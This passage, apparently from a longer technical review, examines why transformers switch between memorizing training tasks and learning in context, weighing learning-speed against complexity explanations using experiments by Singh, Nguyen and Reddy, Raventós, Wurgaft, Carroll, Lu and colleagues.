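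Both strategies used the same second layer. Singh and colleagues took versions of a network from throughout training and gave each one the second layer from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of any but the earliest versions. When they instead froze the first layer at a given point in training, the switch between strategies stopped there. Before the switch, the first-layer heads attended to the previous position, which attaches each image to its label. During the switch, they began attending to their own position.

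This sharing helps the network learn to copy. On data that only copying could solve, a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the usual data. Even a second layer from a network trained only on the memory strategy helped, if it was taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences. Layers taken before then hadn't developed enough, and those taken later were probably too specialized.

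But a fully developed memory strategy prevented copying from appearing. So there is still a race between the two strategies, but the slower one helps the faster one early on. Singh and colleagues call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

They also built a small mathematical model in which each strategy needs three parts and shares two of them with the other. In this model, the faster strategy is temporary only if the slower one eventually reaches a lower loss. Based on this result, they tried to make copying last by replacing the matching image in the context with an exact copy of the image to label, which made matching easier without affecting memory. The networks then kept copying until the end of training, and so did larger transformers with 12 layers.

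### Does sharing undermine the assumption of independence?

The derivation of Nguyen and Reddy's formula requires that the time to learn copying doesn't depend on $M$, except through the errors that memorization removes. If memorizing also builds a part that copying needs, a longer list could delay both. The threshold would then not have to grow as $k^{1/\nu}$, even if the network still used whichever strategy formed first.

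Independence is more plausible in Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, because its feed-forward network can memorize a label from the last item alone, without attention. Singh and colleagues' networks had no feed-forward layers, so attention had to handle both memorization and in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy's predicted exponents also closely matched the measured ones, which suggests that any sharing in their transformer had little effect.

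*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that, in the Markov-chain networks, slowing the pair generalizer didn't affect learning of the single-symbol memorizer. Speeding up the memorizer likewise didn't affect how fast the pair generalizer formed when there were many chains. Both tests used numbers of chains far from the threshold, where one circuit clearly dominates, so they don't show that the circuits are independent when they compete closely.

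Sharing also seems to depend on which two strategies one compares. The pair generalizer and the pair memorizer both need a first layer that attends to the previous symbol, but the single-symbol memorizer needs one that averages over the whole sequence. The generalizer competes with the single-symbol memorizer at the lower threshold, so the two are more likely to interfere with each other there than to help.

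### Is speed just how a network trades off complexity?

Defenders of the complexity account could reply that a list of $M$ random labels becomes more complex as it grows, and that more complex solutions usually take longer to learn. The memorizing time $M^{0.7}$ might then be how the complexity penalty appears during training. On this view, the complexity account describes the outcome of a tradeoff, and the learning-speed account describes the mechanism behind the same tradeoff.

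Wurgaft and colleagues allow for this explanation, because they derive their model partly from assumptions about learning, such as the power law for the loss. Reddy also co-authored their paper. They based their classification problem on an earlier version of Nguyen and Reddy's, and their formula fitted it well. But they added noise to the items, which gives memorizing a fit advantage that it lacks in the noise-free version.

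Without that advantage, the complexity account has trouble explaining why the simplified model ever memorizes. If both strategies fit equally well, the inequality $N\,\Delta L(M) > \Delta K(M)$ favours memorizing only when it is simpler than copying. Copying needs two numbers in the simplified model, while storing a list of several thousand random labels takes at least one bit per label. The model should therefore copy at every list size Nguyen and Reddy tested, but it memorizes when the lists are shorter. Learning speed explains this result, because the memorizing part removes the errors before the attention part has learned anything from them.

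The two accounts also disagree about experiments that change how fast a network learns one solution but leave the fit and complexity of both solutions nearly unchanged. A tradeoff based only on fit and complexity predicts that the threshold stays where it is. Three such experiments exist:

| Change | Prediction of the speed account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer contexts in the copying problem | Threshold rises as $k^{1.43}$ | Threshold rose as $k^{1.41}$ |
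| Equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels in every context | Copying often fails to develop | Threshold rose greatly, and many networks never copied |
| Slower learning in the Markov-chain generalizer | Threshold rises | Threshold roughly doubled |

Context length is an imperfect control, because attention has to be slightly sharper to pick one item out of 200 than out of 100. But in the simplified model, $a$ only has to rise by about 0.7, which hardly makes copying more complex.

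In ordinary contexts, the majority label is slightly more likely to be the right answer, because the missing label belongs to one of the context items. The network learns this weak rule first, which makes $b$ positive, and a positive $b$ then makes $a$ grow. In the second experiment, Nguyen and Reddy gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, so there was no majority label to learn from. Copying was still as simple and accurate as before, but many networks no longer learned it.

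The third experiment, the slowed-learning test from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, comes closest to changing only learning speed, because it didn't change the network's predictions for any given weights. The longer training can't have raised the threshold, since it only gave the generalizing circuit more time to form.

The twofold rise in the threshold is in the predicted direction, but the experiment doesn't test a predicted size. If the exponent of 0.7 from the copying problem applied to Markov chains, making the generalizer form ten times as late would raise the threshold about 27-fold. But the experimenters applied the tenfold slowdown to only one of the two attention steps that the circuit needs. According to their theory of how the circuit forms, the timing depends mainly on the other step, in which the second layer matches the current symbol with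 its earlier occurrences.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* also gives a reason why a small early lead can decide the outcome. Suppose a network mixes the predictions of two circuits with weights $\vartheta$ and $1 - \vartheta$. Training increases the weight of the circuit that currently predicts better. Each circuit's weight also scales its gradients, so the circuit that falls behind learns more slowly. If the weights adjust faster than the circuits do, the early leader can win even if the other circuit would have ended up more accurate.

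Defenders of the complexity account could include these effects by defining complexity as how hard it is for training to reach a solution. But this measure would depend on the starting weights, the balance of labels and the size of the gradients, so it would no longer describe the solution itself. Researchers would also have to study the speed of learning to calculate it.

These results favour speed as the explanation for which solution a network learns first. They provide less evidence about what happens afterwards, when a network that already generalizes can still lower its loss by memorizing. In regression, memorizing has this advantage from the start. Nguyen and Reddy's formula omits it, and they measured the memorizing exponent only for their classification problem.

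A further experiment could separate the accounts more sharply by first training the feed-forward part of the copying network alone until it has memorized 20,000 items, about twice the usual threshold, and then training the whole network without weight decay. If the network ends up with the simplest solution that fits, it should eventually switch to copying. If learning speed decides the outcome, it should keep memorizing, because there are no errors left from which it could learn to copy.

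## Would longer training always bring memorization back?

Both Bayesian accounts imply that a network that matches ridge regression at the end of training would eventually memorize if training continued. When the list of tasks is finite, the memorizing predictor always has some fit advantage, so the evidence for it keeps growing with training. The complexity penalty stays fixed in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the switching time and grows only logarithmically in the free-energy formula, so the evidence must eventually outgrow it.

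That point could lie far beyond any practical run. As an invented example, suppose a network trained on 128 tasks switches after 100,000 steps, and the switching time grows as $M^{1.5}$. With 4,096 tasks the switch would come after 18 million steps, and with 32,768 tasks after 410 million. In a run of 500,000 steps, a network trained on either of these larger sets would look just like one that never memorizes. Wurgaft and colleagues say that the time to the switch "can approach infinity" as the two predictors become alike, but their formula gives a finite time for any finite number of tasks.

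The conclusion also depends on the total evidence growing without limit. In Wurgaft and colleagues' derivation, step $n$ adds evidence in proportion to $1/n^{\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, the total grows without limit. If $\alpha = 2$, it has a ceiling, and the first ten steps supply 94% of it. Networks could then never memorize a list whose complexity penalty exceeds that ceiling. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is below 1, so eventual memorization is partly built into their model.

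### The case for a lasting boundary

To test whether their networks were undertrained, Raventós and colleagues trained the 4-layer one for 2 million steps of 512 sequences, about a billion sequences in total. Its crossing point stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. With few tasks, the network's distance to ridge regression fell to a minimum and then rose as the network began to memorize. Above the threshold, the distance fell throughout the run, much as it did in a network trained on unlimited tasks, and the two networks ended with similar accuracy.

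With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the training time at which a network came closest to ridge regression grew as $M^{0.47}$, so each doubling of the number of tasks, $M$, delayed it by about 39%. With more tasks, the distance from ridge regression never started to rise. The trend predicts that with $2^{12}$ tasks it should start to rise less than twice as late as with $2^{10}$. Raventós and colleagues therefore argue that networks above the threshold learn in a different way, not just more slowly.

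The break is good evidence against a simple delay, but it occurs at slightly too few tasks. The turning points disappear above $2^{10}$ tasks, while the crossing point is above $2^{11}$. A network trained on a number of tasks between these values can apparently show no turning point within a run, even though more data moves it away from ridge regression.

The other weakness is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. In the long runs, it rose for 250,000 steps and then fell steadily to zero. The last quarter of the run contributes only 7% of the learning rate summed over all 2 million steps, so the weights of a network due to start memorizing then would hardly have changed. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and used a decaying rate.

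### Do the networks share a loss basin?

Two networks share a loss basin if one can move between them in weight space without the loss rising much. The weight-averaging experiment described earlier tests for this by measuring how much the training loss rises when two networks' weights are averaged. Raventós and colleagues paired networks trained on lists of tasks with networks trained on unlimited tasks, using 16 pairs for each list size and six pairs of unlimited-task networks as a baseline. For long lists, averaging hardly raised the loss. Networks trained on long lists were also closer in weight space to the unlimited-task networks than those trained on short lists were.

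This confirms that the finished networks had learned nearly the same solution as networks that had no list to memorize. It doesn't show whether they would have kept that solution with longer training, because the loss within a basin may slope gently from ridge regression towards memorizing.

For a finite list of tasks, ridge regression never gives the lowest possible training loss. If a network's predictions moved 1% of the way from ridge regression to the memorizing predictor, its excess training loss would fall by about 2%. So training can settle at ridge regression only if no small change to the network's weights moves its predictions in that direction. Measuring the slope of the loss after training, on the network's own list of tasks, would test this more directly than averaging weights does.

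### Wurgaft and colleagues' reply

Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute the idea that the boundary is lasting. They object that a network's absolute distance to ridge regression can fall just because the network is getting better at regression in general. Their networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks approached both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but approached the memorizing one faster, so their relative distance to ridge regression kept rising. The researchers expect all their networks to move away from ridge regression eventually, though perhaps only after very long training.

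Wurgaft and colleagues are right that a falling distance to ridge regression doesn't rule out slow memorization. But 256 and 512 tasks are well below the crossing point for even Raventós and colleagues' smaller network, which is as wide as theirs. Raventós and colleagues also saw memorization return at such list sizes. The disagreement concerns lists of several thousand tasks or more, where the relative distance is also hardest to measure because the two predictors nearly agree. Wurgaft and colleagues' runs contained 12.8 million sequences, an eightieth of the billion in the long runs, and used longer contexts and less noise, so their threshold may differ.

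A rising relative distance could also level off before it reaches 0.5. If it leveled off at 0.2, for example, the network would stay closer to ridge regression however long it trained. In some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks, the distance did level off early.

### Two measures of when memorization returns

Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the switching time, when the network has moved halfway to the memorizing predictor, grows faster than $M$. Raventós and colleagues measured the turning point, when the network stops approaching ridge regression, and found that it grows only as $M^{0.47}$. The two results are compatible because they describe different moments in training.

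A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the network's general error falls as $c/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps, and the weight on the memorizing predictor grows as $\sqrt{N}$, reaching one half at the switching time $N^*$. If $D$ is the squared distance between the two predictors, the network's squared distance to ridge regression is

$$\frac{c}{N} + \frac{D}{4}\,\frac{N}{N^*},$$

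which is smallest at $N = 2\sqrt{cN^*/D}$. With $c = 100$ and $D = 1$, a network that switches at step 10,000 turns at step 2,000. If the switch comes four times as late, at step 40,000, the turning point is only twice as late, at step 4,000. The turning point can therefore grow more slowly than $M$ while the switching time grows in proportion to $M$ or faster.

The exponent of 0.47 isn't fixed by the regression problem either. Carroll and colleagues recorded the step with the lowest loss on new tasks, which is the same turning point because a network's excess loss on new tasks equals its squared distance to ridge regression. It moved from step 2,570 with 16 tasks to step 29,700 with 256 tasks, an exponent of about 0.9. Differences in learning-rate schedules may explain part of the gap. While the learning rate is rising from zero, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total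 learning rate a network receives, so counting steps understates long delays.

Neither exponent explains why the turning points suddenly disappear. In the simple model, the turning point moves smoothly later as $N^*$ grows and $D$ shrinks. A sudden disappearance requires either a run that ended too soon or a delay that becomes infinite at a finite number of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports that, for Markov chains, the time to memorization appeared to grow without limit as the number of chains approached 7,000. If regression networks behave the same way, the boundary will remain however long they train, but if the delay grows as any fixed power of $M$, long enough training will remove it.

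### Does the learning rate decide?

When the learning rate stayed constant, some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks levelled off before memorizing fully. This was especially clear at 256 tasks.

To explain this, they draw "a very rough parallel" with Gibbs sampling, which explores possible states at random. At temperature $T$, the sampler visits each state with probability proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, where $L$ is the state's loss. If the temperature falls slowly enough, the sampler settles in the state with the lowest loss. A network's learning rate may act like the temperature, because larger steps add more noise to training.

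This parallel also suggests that longer training might not always bring memorization back. At a fixed temperature, a loss gap of $\Delta L$ contributes $\Delta L/T$ to the log odds, however long the sampler runs. If many more weight settings produce the generalizing solution, it can stay more probable forever despite its worse fit. A constant learning rate would then create a lasting boundary. Lowering the rate would move that boundary to a larger number of tasks, but training for more steps at the same rate would not move it.

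Wurgaft and colleagues tested the idea by annealing, or lowering the learning rate during training. They made the rate proportional to the inverse square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps reduced it tenfold. Some networks trained on the urn and regression tasks then followed the predicted path to memorization more closely.

Memorization returned in the extended runs described earlier, on 256 and 512 tasks, which also used annealing. These runs are the best evidence that a network can generalize for a very long time and still end up memorizing. But annealing had less effect as training went on, which slowed memorization.

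These long runs used urns, but the original claim of a lasting boundary was about regression. In regression, annealing worked when the learning rate warmed up over 500 steps but largely failed when it warmed up over 5,000. Some settings that followed the prediction in shorter runs also levelled off in longer ones. The model's formula explains neither result, so these runs don't justify extrapolating from 512 urns to tens of thousands of regression tasks.

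The long regression runs of Raventós and colleagues ended with a learning rate of zero, but this doesn't settle the question either. The guarantee for Gibbs sampling requires the temperature to fall extremely slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Between step 1,000 and step 10 million, a logarithmic schedule lowers the temperature by a factor of only about 2.3, while an inverse-square-root schedule lowers it by a factor of 100. Cooling faster can freeze a system before it reaches its lowest loss. A network whose learning rate falls linearly to zero might therefore stay at ridge regression only because its weights can no longer change.

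### Why did Carroll and colleagues' networks stay at ridge regression?

Carroll and colleagues' theory predicts that networks should eventually memorize at every $M$, yet their networks trained on 362 or more tasks never stopped behaving like ridge regression. They consider four explanations but don't settle on one.

A memorizing solution can compete only if the network can implement it accurately enough to achieve a lower loss than ridge regression. With enough tasks, this must become impossible. But for limited capacity to be the explanation in Carroll and colleagues' main network, it would have to become impossible at only about 256 tasks. Even 362 tasks consist of just 2,896 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million weights, or about 900 for each number.

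Storage is therefore unlikely to be the problem, but the network also has to compare the examples with every stored task in only two layers. The 4-layer network of Raventós and colleagues has roughly a thirteenth as many weights, yet more data still moved it towards memorizing at over 1,000 tasks, so depth may matter more here than the number of weights. Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, which suggests that capacity plays some part. Nguyen and Reddy also do not rule out capacity limits, although learning speed explained the threshold in their experiments.

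A capacity limit would also have to be quite strict, because the network can gain from memorizing without reproducing the memorizing predictor exactly. Recognizing just a few of the tasks, for example, would still lower the training loss. The limit would have to rule out these partial gains or make them too small to matter.

Undertraining seems unlikely to explain why the networks with 362 and 512 tasks did not leave ridge regression. Longer task lists delay the turning point, but training lasted 150,000 steps. If the trend up to 256 tasks continued, the network with 362 tasks would have turned at about step 40,000 and the one with 512 tasks at about step 55,000.

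A network can take much longer to complete the switch than to turn. The network with 256 tasks turned at step 29,700 and was still between the two predictors 120,000 steps later. But networks above the threshold should at least have started to turn. Undertraining is even less likely under the free-energy formula if every training sequence counts as a full observation, because, as calculated earlier, even the largest possible complexity gap at 362 tasks would delay the switch only until about step 1,500.

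A network may lose plasticity, so that further training has little effect on its solution after an early period. Carroll and colleagues found some support for this in the local learning coefficient, which fell late in training. The fall began at very roughly the time when networks near the threshold would have turned towards memorizing. It may reflect the collapse of internal weights mentioned earlier, and a network that has shut down some of its internal dimensions may have little capacity left to build a memorizing solution.

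This would explain why the turning points stop without assuming a limit on storage. It would also make the boundary depend on how the network was trained, since preventing the collapse should let memorization return at larger $M$. So far the only evidence is that the timing roughly coincides. One could test the explanation by saving copies of a network at several stages of training on unlimited tasks, then continuing to train each copy on 64 tasks with the same learning rate. Networks normally memorize 64 tasks, so if only the early copies did so, the later ones must have lost the ability.

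Raventós and colleagues called the networks' in-context learning non-Bayesian because it departs from the memorizing predictor. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the training could be non-Bayesian instead. The posterior would eventually favour memorizing, but gradient descent can reach that solution only through small changes to one set of weights. In the polygon experiments described earlier, gradient descent never made a switch that the posterior favoured.

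This explanation is plausible but hard to test in its present form, because it doesn't predict the list size at which the two processes diverge. Lost plasticity and a frozen learning rate would be specific versions of it, since neither affects a Bayesian learner.

### A case where training can never bring memorization back

One simplified network has a lasting boundary that can be calculated. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) studied a single attention layer with no feed-forward layers and no softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

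They scale the inputs so that each has a squared length of about 1. After $k$ examples, the network in effect computes a rough estimate of the hidden task vector,

$$u = \frac{d}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i x_i,$$

and predicts the next target as

$$\hat y = x^\top \left( G u + \frac{g}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i^2 \right).$$

Training adjusts only the $d \times d$ matrix $G$ and the vector $g$, which together contain 72 numbers when $d = 8$. Because the prediction is linear in these numbers, Lu and colleagues can solve directly for the weights that minimize the training loss (with a small penalty on large weights) instead of running gradient descent. The network therefore can't be undertrained, stuck or frozen.

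They let the dimension $d$ go to infinity while keeping $M/d$, $k/d$ and $N/d^2$ fixed, where $N$ is the number of training sequences. $N$ has to grow with $d^2$ because the matrix has about $d^2$ entries. In this limit, they find a sharp transition between a network that does well only on its training tasks and one that also solves new tasks.

The reason for the transition is easiest to see with plenty of training sequences. Let $R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$, which measures how much the training vectors vary in each direction, and let $\nu$ be the variance of the noise in each component of $u$. The best matrix is then approximately

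$$G = R\,(R + \nu I_d)^{-1}.$$

In a direction where the training tasks have variance $r$, the network multiplies its rough estimate by $r/(r+\nu)$. If no training vector has a component in some direction, $r = 0$ and the network's final estimate in that direction is zero.

When there are fewer training tasks ($M$) than dimensions ($d$), the tasks leave $d - M$ directions empty. On a new task, the network then misses an average fraction $1 - M/d$ of the task vector's squared length, however many examples it gets. With 4 tasks in 8 dimensions, it misses half. Once $M$ reaches $d$, no direction is empty and this error disappears in the limit of long contexts, so the predicted transition is at $M/d = 1$. Training on more sequences doesn't move the transition, because $G$ is already at its best value.

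### Can linear attention memorize at all?

A linear learner can't memorize in the sense used for transformers, because the memorizing predictor gives each stored task a weight that depends exponentially on its errors, and a linear learner can't compute such weights. In the earlier example with the tasks $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ and a single example at $x = 1$, the memorizing estimate follows an S-shaped curve as $y$ changes. A linear learner can only fit a straight line, and the best one is $0.8y$, which is exactly ridge regression, so it generalizes even with only two tasks to learn.

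Lu and colleagues therefore use "memorization" for a different failure. Below $M = d$, the network has learned which directions its training tasks occupy, but it can't pick out individual tasks. Above $M = d$, no other setting of its weights would give a lower training loss, so there is no puzzle, as there is with the task-diversity threshold, about why the network fits its training data worse than it could.

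The thresholds also differ greatly in size. The table shows the measured regression thresholds divided by the task dimension, which is 8 in each transformer experiment.

| Network | Threshold divided by task dimension ($M/d$) |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, long contexts | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues' 2-layer transformer | 16 to 45 |
| Raventós and colleagues' 4-layer transformer | 256 to 512 |
| Raventós and colleagues' 8-layer transformer | 2,048 to 4,096 |

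The transformer thresholds use different definitions, but none is close to 1 task per dimension. However, Lu and colleagues found that the number of tasks needed grows with dimension in the same way in full transformers, which fits the roughly linear growth that Raventós and colleagues measured. Their theory may explain why the threshold grows in proportion to $d$, or the theory and the measurements may agree for unrelated reasons. The theory doesn't explain why transformers need so many more tasks per dimension, from at least 16 in one network to thousands in another.

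Linear attention, an extreme case of the capacity explanation, still shows that a boundary can last forever when the architecture can't represent the memorizing predictor. Transformers can represent it for short lists of tasks, since they match it there. For long lists, one could train a transformer to imitate the memorizing predictor and check whether its training loss falls below that of ridge regression. If it did, limited capacity couldn't be what keeps an ordinarily trained transformer at ridge regression.

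*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the linear theory to training and test tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. The error on new tasks depends on how well the directions of the test tasks match those the network learned from its list. More training tasks reduce the error when the match is good, but can increase it when the test tasks lie in directions that the training distribution rarely uses. This is probably because each added task teaches the network to rely on further directions of its rough estimate, which adds noise without helping on the test task. The same measure of alignment also predicted the performance of nonlinear transformers, so a larger $M$ doesn't guarantee better generalization even in a network that can't memorize individual tasks.
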